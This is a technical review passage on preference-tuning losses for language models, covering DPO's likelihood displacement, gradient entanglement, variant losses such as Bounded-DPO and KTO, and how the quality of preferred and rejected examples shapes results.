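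The idea of a penalty that fades is older than preference tuning. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. They kept the usual log-likelihood loss and added a penalty on each unwanted token $c$,

$$-\log\big(1 - p(c)\big).$$

In one version, the unwanted tokens were words that had already appeared in the passage. In another, the model wrote its own continuation, and the loss then penalised the words in any repeated sequence. The table shows results on Wikipedia text when the model always picks the most likely next word. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

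| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Penalties on earlier words | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Penalties on repeats in the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

Penalising the model's own repeats for only 1,500 updates reduced repetition more than penalties on the fixed text did, without making predictions worse. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the baseline in 82% of comparisons when both models used beam search, which looks for a likely sequence rather than a likely next word.

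The gradient explains why these penalties did little damage:

$$\nabla \log(1-p) = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p.$$

An ordinary negative update lowers a token's logit by $1-p$ per unit step, where $p$ is the token's probability. The unlikelihood penalty lowers it by $p$, so its effect weakens as the token becomes less likely. The two are equally strong at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.9$ the unlikelihood penalty is nine times as strong as the ordinary update, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 1/99 as strong.

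In the four-answer example, penalising the wrong answer with probability 0.05 through $\log p$ lowered the combined probability of the two correct answers by 0.049 per unit step. The unlikelihood penalty lowers it by only 0.003. When the penalised answer is the wrong one with probability 0.60, the unlikelihood penalty raises that combined probability by 0.22, compared with 0.14 through $\log p$.

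Later work on reinforcement learning arrived at similar penalties. Feng and colleagues' penalty for a problem with one correct answer has exactly this form, and both Le Roux and colleagues and Huo and colleagues used fading penalties to stabilise training on old answers. However, the original formula doesn't work when a long answer is treated as a single unit. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so the penalty is practically zero from the start. A fading penalty on long answers therefore has to work token by token or measure probability relative to something else, such as the reference model.

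### Likelihood displacement

DPO's penalty on a rejected answer fades only as the gap between the two answers in the pair grows, so it can do a lot of damage before then. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement for a common result in which the average log-probability of the preferred examples falls during training even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

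To rule out complicated causes, they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one pair.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
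| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None reported |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None reported |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The figures are averages over ten prompts and give the largest drop at any point in training, so the final probabilities may be higher. Other spellings of the preferred token gained probability in every case. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability.

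This differs from the earlier calculation, in which a positive and a negative update on the same context cancelled for every other answer, because that calculation gave each answer its own logit. In a real network, a token's logit is the product of a vector for that token and the network's internal state (the hidden state), which all tokens share. Training moves the hidden state towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's, which changes every logit.

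A one-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain. Suppose the token vectors lie on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. To favour No over Never, training moves the hidden state by $-1 - (-2) = +1$, towards agreement. The logits then change by −2 for Never, −1 for No and +1 for Yes. The gap between No and Never grows as intended, but Yes gains the most. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the preferred token's logit directly, so displacement occurs only when the effect through the hidden state is larger.

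For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden states along the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

They trained models on sets of 512 pairs chosen by this score. The preferred examples became more probable when scores were low and lost more probability as scores rose. The number of words that differed between the two answers did not predict displacement.

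However, the score partly measures length. If every hidden state were the same vector $h$, the score would equal $L_w(L_l - L_w)\lVert h\rVert^2$, where $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so it would be positive whenever the rejected answer was longer. Razin and colleagues noticed this pattern in real data and corrected for length in their next experiment.

That experiment trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model preferred refusals. In over 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals, so training penalised one refusal in favour of another. On the training prompts, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on test prompts. The models had sampled the rejected refusals themselves, so squeezing, which requires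 the rejected answer to be unlikely already, probably did not start the decline.

Filtering the training data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop. Adding a log-likelihood term for the preferred answers to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. High-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two harmful answers, so filtering mostly left pairs that contrasted refusing with complying. The main problem here was the choice of pairs, which changing the loss only partly corrected.

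### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a general condition for when the preferred answer loses probability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After a small DPO step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx c\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

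where $c$ is positive. They call this gradient entanglement because each answer's change depends on the other answer's gradient. The preferred answer gains and the rejected one loses only if

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle \le \min\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2, \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

If the inner product of the two answers' gradients lies between the gradients' squared lengths, the probabilities of both answers move in the same direction. Both probabilities fall when the rejected answer has the longer gradient, which Yuan and colleagues observed in most cases.

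Multiplying the rejected term by a coefficient $f$ changes its weight relative to the preferred term. The table uses squared lengths of 4 for the preferred answer and 9 for the rejected one, with an inner product of 5.

| Coefficient $f$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 0 (positive updates only) | +4 | +5 | −1 |

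Training on the preferred answer without penalizing the rejected one raises the rejected answer's probability even more, because the two share so much text. Some penalty is needed to separate them, but the full DPO penalty also lowers the preferred answer's probability.

Yuan and colleagues tested how text shared by the preferred and rejected answers affects training, using the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred label became more likely. When identical words followed the label, the preferred answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the two contrasting words pointed in opposite directions, while those for the shared words pointed in nearly the same direction.

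The experiment supports the explanation but not the exact condition for a preferred answer to gain probability. In Yuan and colleagues' measurements, the preferred answers with shared endings met that condition but lost probability. Yuan and colleagues suspect the small-step approximation is too loose. Their proof that single-token pairs avoid this drop assumes frozen hidden states, which may be why it doesn't cover Razin and colleagues' single-token failures.

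### Five changes to the loss

DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model.

The simplest protection is to add a log-likelihood term for the preferred answer, $-\alpha \log \pi(y_w)$, to the loss. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that this term is strong at common settings. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the preferred answer starts with a coefficient of 1.05 and the rejected one with 0.05, a negative-to-positive ratio of about 0.05. The DPO part then shrinks as the gap between the two answers grows, so training increasingly resembles supervised fine-tuning.

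**DPO-Positive.** Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper *Smaug* introduced a term that acts only when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability. In Cho and colleagues' notation, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda\max(0, -\hat r_w)\big).$$

When the preferred answer's probability is below its reference value, the expression inside $\sigma$ in DPO-Positive becomes $(1+\lambda)\hat r_w - \hat r_l$, so the preferred answer gets $1+\lambda$ times the weight of the rejected one. Otherwise, the loss is ordinary DPO. In a small test with four possible answers per prompt, DPO-Positive kept the probability of preferred answers from falling but sometimes hardly raised it, and some answers outside the training pairs still became more likely.

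**DPO-Shift.** Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the weight on the rejected answer directly:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - f\,\hat r_l\big), \qquad 0 < f < 1.$$

They prove that a smaller $f$ leaves the preferred answer with a higher probability than a DPO step does whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This condition held for 71% of the test pairs they measured. A smaller $f$ also narrows the gap between the answers, as in the table above. On test data, lower coefficients gave the preferred answers higher probabilities but made the model rank fewer pairs correctly.

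With a coefficient only slightly above 1, $f = 1.05$, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. The formula suggests that this happened because the model could reduce the loss by making both answers less likely. If both log-probabilities fall by 100 and $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises by $0.1 \times 100 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, which lowers the loss. The same change increases the loss when $f = 0.95$ and leaves it unchanged in DPO, where $f = 1$. Arnal and colleagues' runs on old data were similarly sensitive to small shifts of the baseline.

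**Bounded-DPO.** Cho and colleagues replace the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\,\pi(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l).$$

The mixture can never fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, so the model cannot keep reducing the loss by suppressing the rejected answer. Compared with DPO, the rejected answer's update has an extra factor of

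$$\frac{\lambda\rho}{\lambda\rho + 1 - \lambda}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this factor starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when the answer is ten times less likely than at the start and to 0.01 when it is a hundred times less likely. The penalty also works for long answers because it depends on the answer's probability relative to the start.

Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the preferred answer keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability if the loss never rises. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it can lose at most half. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

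**Gate-DPO.** Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply $\hat r_l$ by a gate that depends on how likely the rejected answer is under the current model:

$$g = \sigma\big(a\,(s - \tau)\big).$$

In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, with $a = 50$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The gate is then 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.08 at $s = 0.05$. Another version sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ to 0.005, and its gate never drops below 0.44.

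The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M after training on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one.

| Training | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | 14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |
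| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.3 | −3.9 | 8.9 |

A fall of 11.9 means DPO made a typical preferred answer about 150,000 times less likely. DPO-Shift barely reduced the fall here, although Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a lower coefficient would have reduced it more.

The gate also strengthens the updates toward preferred answers, so weaker penalties on rejected answers may not explain the whole effect. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer's log-ratio is 0 and the rejected answer's is −10. A gate of 0.1 shrinks the gap used in the loss, which raises the preferred answer's coefficient by 77% compared with DPO.

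Gate-DPO raised the preferred answers in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but ordinary DPO did not always cause displacement in these tests either. It lowered the preferred answers by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's data and raised them by 1.13 for the same model on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

### Whether less displacement gives better answers

Yang and colleagues' sweep is the most informative test because it reduces displacement in small steps. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, out of 10, for answers on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark.

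| Coefficient on the rejected answer | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Halving the weight on rejected answers, to a coefficient of 0.5, made the preferred answers most likely but gave the lowest scores of any tuned model. It removed 45% of DPO's improvement for Llama and 73% for Qwen. Coefficients from 0.8 to 0.9 scored slightly better than DPO for Llama, but no fixed coefficient beat DPO for Qwen. Gradually raising the coefficient from 0.95 to 1 gave Qwen its best score, 7.04.

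Likelihood did not predict these scores well. With a coefficient of 0.95, perplexity on the preferred test answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, yet neither model scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench. DPO-Shift did win direct comparisons with DPO at coefficients near 1. But the judge in those comparisons saw the dataset's reference answer and also rated how close each response came to it, which favours a model that keeps such answers likely.

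The other remedies produced small or uncertain gains. Cho and colleagues tested the losses on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, and on GSM8K. Bounded-DPO scored highest in all three comparisons.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with log-likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
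| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Each result comes from one training run, and sampling error alone is nearly two points on 541 prompts, so the IFEval differences could be due to chance. For Gate-DPO and similar gated losses, two judge models preferred the gated version in all 32 comparisons, by margins of 52% to 69%. These comparisons used only 30 prompts and shared the same models, so they are much weaker evidence than 32 independent tests.

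Preventing displacement matters much more in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where the lost probability went to harmful answers, than in general chat, where much of it may go to answers that are just as good. The preferred examples may also be unremarkable, since their label only means that they beat one alternative. The average log-probability of the preferred examples can fall in any of these cases, so a fall is a reason to check what the model now writes rather than proof that training has failed.

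### KTO and loss aversion

The losses above all need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for answers that people have simply marked as desirable or undesirable, with a separate coefficient for each. With $r$ for an answer's log-ratio to the reference model, training maximises

$$\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) \ \text{for desirable answers}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) \ \text{for undesirable ones}.$$

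The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. The logistic function flattens at both ends, so an answer has the most influence when its log-ratio $r$ is near $z_0$. KTO's penalties therefore fade without a separate gate. With $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty has 3% of its maximum strength once an answer's log-ratio is 50 below $z_0$.

It seems essential that updates fade. Replacing the logistic function with a straight line, which keeps every update equally strong, lowered accuracy on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 6.1. Huo and colleagues also predict, from their analysis, endless drift when data is reused with constant, equal weights.

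The name, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, refers to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. One of its findings is loss aversion. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the typical person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Copying this would mean setting $\lambda_U$ well above $\lambda_D$. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le \frac{3}{2},$$

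where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. This corresponds to a negative-to-positive ratio between 0.67 and 1. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, $\lambda_D$ should be 10 to 15 times $\lambda_U$. The adjustment worked well in one test, in which KTO still beat DPO after the researchers had discarded 90% of the desirable answers.

They chose the range from experiments. They suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, but expect the opposite for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on equal numbers of good and bad answers, with $\lambda_U = 1$.

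| $\lambda_D$ | Negative-to-positive ratio | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

These results support equal weights more than extra weight on desirable answers. A ratio of 1.33, outside the recommended range, did as well as 0.75 on GSM8K and better on BIG-Bench Hard. Loss aversion does not justify the coefficients either. It describes how people feel about gains and losses, which is a separate question from how strongly each example should change a model. Its factor of 2.25 is also beyond the ratio in the first row, which has by far the worst score on BIG-Bench Hard.

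### Learning from rejected answers alone

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, also set the two weights openly. Their method, PMPO, maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi(y)] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves only the rejected answers and the last term, which keeps the model close to the reference model. This term is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning, with weight $\beta$, on the reference model's outputs, so it provides positive updates even when the data contain no accepted answers.

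With the right $\beta$, this negative-only objective is the same as a positive-only one. Let $q$ be the share of the reference model's answers that are rejected. Averages over all answers, accepted ones and rejected ones satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log\pi] = (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi] + q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi].$$

Setting $\beta = 1/q$ and leaving out constants gives

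$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi] + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log\pi] = \frac{1-q}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi].$$

Imitating all the answers, with weight $\beta$, and subtracting the rejected ones can leave only the good ones. If half the answers are rejected, the right value of $\beta$ is 2, which is also the researchers' default for negative-only training. With $\beta = 4$, Huo and colleagues' formula implies that rejected answers would keep a third of the probability. With $\beta$ below 1, the penalties on rejected answers outweigh the imitation term, and training has no stable end point.

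The experiments fit this analysis. On simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid walk, negative-only training worked only with $\beta$ above about 1 and could collapse quickly without the tie. Positive-only training worked equally well at every $\beta$ from 0 to 2. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained the language model Gemma 2B on its own answers, scored by a reward model. Training on both kinds of answer raised the reward fastest, but it was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. This made the answers worse partway through training, as judged by GPT-4.

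The tie needs an accurate estimate of the KL divergence. For language models, the researchers computed it exactly at each token by summing over the whole vocabulary. A noisy estimate from a few samples might not reliably restrain the penalties.

Negative examples had their largest advantage in a task where a robot stacks objects. The researchers had 140,000 recorded episodes and labelled individual actions as good or bad in the first 40,000. In the table, "imitation" means copying all 140,000 episodes.

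| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Imitation and good actions | 26 |
| Imitation and penalties on bad actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Adding penalties for bad actions to imitation raised the reward by 53 points, while adding extra weight on good actions raised it by only 2. The recordings already contained plenty of good behaviour, and the penalties stopped the model from copying the bad behaviour. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make this effect strong, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what would happen with typical data.

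## Experiments that change the quality of one side of the data

Even when the loss stays the same, the result of preference tuning depends on which answers go into the pairs. Two studies applied DPO to the same checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred examples matters most, while Geng and colleagues found that mediocre preferred examples can work as well as excellent ones if the rejected examples are worse.

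### Changing one side at a time

Pan and colleagues gathered five answers to each prompt in two public datasets, Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) and UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts), and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then either kept the best answer as the preferred example and varied the rejected one, or kept the worst answer as the rejected example and varied the preferred one.

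The table shows the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model favours the trained model's answers over a fixed baseline model's, with a correction for answer length. The gap is the difference between the mean reward scores of the preferred and rejected examples.

| Preferred / rejected | Score of preferred | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
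|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | – | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | −4.9 | 3.6 | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | −4.2 | 4.4 | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | −3.2 | 5.3 | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | −0.9 | 7.6 | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | −0.9 | 4.0 | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | −0.9 | 3.3 | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | −0.9 | 2.3 | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

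Improving the preferred example from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval. Worsening the rejected example from high to worst added only 2.9 points, even though it changed the example's reward score by more. Improving the preferred example also widens the reward gap between the two examples, but this explains little of the difference. Pairs with a best preferred example and a low rejected one have nearly the same gap as pairs with a low preferred example and a worst rejected one, yet training on them scores 8.7 points higher.

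Pan and colleagues tested this more directly with six further datasets, some of which share the same preferred examples.

| Score of preferred | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Raising the quality of both answers while keeping the gap between them roughly constant added 8.7 points at the wide gap and 7.1 at the narrow one. Replacing only the rejected examples to widen the gap added 1.4 and 0.8 points. Better preferred examples therefore have a real advantage on this benchmark, but the advantage was much smaller on others. At the wide gap, better answers added about 3 points on the knowledge test MMLU and on IFEval, and less than 1 on GSM8K.

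Three other results from the same paper make the rejected examples look more useful. The low/worst pairs produced 55% of the best/worst pairs' AlpacaEval gain, even though their preferred examples ranked fourth out of five. (On the smaller Open Assistant data, low/worst pairs raised AlpacaEval by 2.5 points but lowered IFEval by 7.8.)

Plain fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers, without rejected examples, produced a model that scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, almost as high as DPO on best/worst pairs. But it scored lower than DPO on TruthfulQA (57.1 versus 62.2) and IFEval (74.1 versus 77.4). The rejected examples contributed little to the AlpacaEval score and more to the other two.

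The source of the rejected examples also mattered. When the researchers put the model's own answers into 10% of the best/low pairs, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than any they got by varying the rejected tier. They report that the preferred examples stayed the same, which would mean the new rejected examples caused the whole gain. However, their written procedure also lets a model answer replace the preferred example if it scores higher.

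### Pairs of weak answers

Geng and colleagues asked whether a model can learn from answers that are no better than its own. They removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and compared DPO on the remaining pairs with plain fine-tuning on the preferred examples alone. In another test, the preferred examples were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers and the rejected ones came from the 3B model. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks.

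| Model and preferred examples | Before training | Fine-tuning on preferred | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, weaker models' answers | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, weaker models' answers | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, its own answers | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Fine-tuning on the preferred examples hurt performance each time, while DPO on the same examples helped slightly. Reversing the pairs in the last test lowered the average to 63.2, so the gain depended on which answer was preferred.

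In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three such sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. These pairs taught it to write more headings but not when to stop. When the preferred and rejected answers both had three sections, DPO barely changed the count.

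The main experiment used the 271,000 prompts of the Tülu 3 preference dataset. In the original dataset, strong models wrote the answers and GPT-4o chose between them. Geng and colleagues instead took every preferred example from one small model and every rejected example from a smaller model of the same family, without using a judge. The table shows averages over eleven benchmarks. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 before this training.

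| Pairs | Average score of the preferred examples' author | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model matches Tülu on average but is much better at some tasks. It scores 63.1 on MATH against Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's gain there could come from imitation. Imitation could not explain Tülu's gain on IFEval, where it improved from 71.3 to 78.6 by learning from a model that scores 64.0. It also could not explain the gain on GSM8K with the Llama pairs, where Tülu went from 76.0 to 81.5 but the model that wrote the preferred examples scores 75.7.

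To see what limits the effect, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap in ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Better preferred examples also helped until they were about as good as Tülu's own answers, but improving them further added little. Plain fine-tuning, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and its gains kept growing with their quality.

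Tülu got worse with two pairings, in which the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

### Why errors in weak answers can cancel

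Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their result for logistic regression. A student classifier trains to prefer a stronger teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct direction. On average, training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. That difference always has a component in the correct direction, because the stronger teacher is closer to it. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors.

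In their example, an 80% accurate student learns from teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%. If the teachers' errors are random, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. But the improvement can be tiny. When the errors of the student and both teachers are unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2% during this training, then falls to 57% if training continues for very long.

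If the two teachers err in the same direction and differ only in how far, most of the error cancels in the difference, and the student can reach 87%. This may be one reason pairing two models from the same family works well, since they probably make many of the same mistakes. Geng and colleagues did not compare same-family pairs with mixed ones, so this is a guess.

### How both findings can be true

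In the formula for the DPO optimum, the ratio of preferred to rejected frequencies multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so either finding can follow from it. To see when, treat quality as a single number and suppose that the preferred, rejected and reference answers to a prompt follow bell curves with means $m_w$, $m_l$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$. If the curves are equally wide, the optimum has the mean

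$$m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{m_w - m_l}{\beta}.$$

Only the gap matters here, and the model can end up far beyond the preferred examples, as it did with the bold headings.

If the preferred examples vary less than the rejected ones, absolute quality matters too. Let $k$ be the variance of the preferred examples divided by that of the rejected ones. For small $\beta$, the mean of the optimum approaches

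$$m_w + \frac{k}{1-k}\,(m_w - m_l), \qquad 0 < k < 1.$$

This has the same form as Huo and colleagues' end point for fixed weights, with $k$ in place of the negative-to-positive ratio. Improving the preferred examples by one unit now helps $1/k$ times as much as worsening the rejected ones by one unit. At $k = 0.2$ it helps five times as much, roughly the imbalance in Pan and colleagues' sweeps. $k$ can't be estimated from their data, because each dataset contains only one pair per prompt. The calculation shows that the two findings are compatible, but it doesn't show that differences in spread caused them.

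The choice of benchmark explains another part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues found their largest effect on AlpacaEval, and a gain of 8.7 points on that test alone would raise the average across Geng and colleagues' eleven benchmarks by only 0.8 points.

Even so, the results conflict on whether the quality of the preferred examples limits what the model can learn. Pan and colleagues describe that quality as a ceiling, but Geng and colleagues' experiment rules out a strict ceiling. In it, Tülu reached 36.1 on AlpacaEval with preferred examples from a model that itself scores 17.8. That is close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got from their best pairs, although Geng and colleagues used about six times as many prompts.

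Pan and colleagues did not report how answers from the starting model, Tülu, would score on their scale, so it is unclear whether even their "low" examples were worse than what it already wrote. To separate the two accounts, researchers could score Tülu's answers with the same reward model, then train on pairs whose preferred examples fall below, at and above that level, with several sizes of gap between preferred and rejected. For comparison, they could fine-tune on the preferred examples alone. If preferred quality sets a limit, pairs with preferred examples below the model's level should fail at every gap size. If contrast is enough, those pairs should help, and raising preferred quality above the model's level should add little when the gap is fixed.

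### Choosing the rejected example from many samples

A common way to build pairs is to sample several answers from the model, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that taking more samples can make the results worse. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval score was 45.2 with five samples per prompt and 42.0 with 400.

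They then selected answers at seven points in each prompt's reward distribution: the mean, one and two standard deviations on either side, and the two extremes. Training four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings produced 84 trained models. The table shows a follow-up with 400 samples per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8 before training.

| Rejected example | Preferred: highest score | Preferred: two standard deviations above the mean |
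|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two above | 28.4 | – |

Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the answer two standard deviations below the mean score, but their table supports a looser rule. When the highest-scoring answer is preferred, rejecting anything from the mean to two standard deviations below it gives nearly the same result, and differences of a point or so on 805 questions could be chance. The clear failures occur when the rejected example is either almost as good as the preferred one or the worst of all 400 answers.

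Their practical recipe uses the lowest of five random samples as the rejected example and the highest of a much larger number as the preferred one. For a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the recipe stays in the range where the table's results change little and doesn't aim for exactly two standard deviations.

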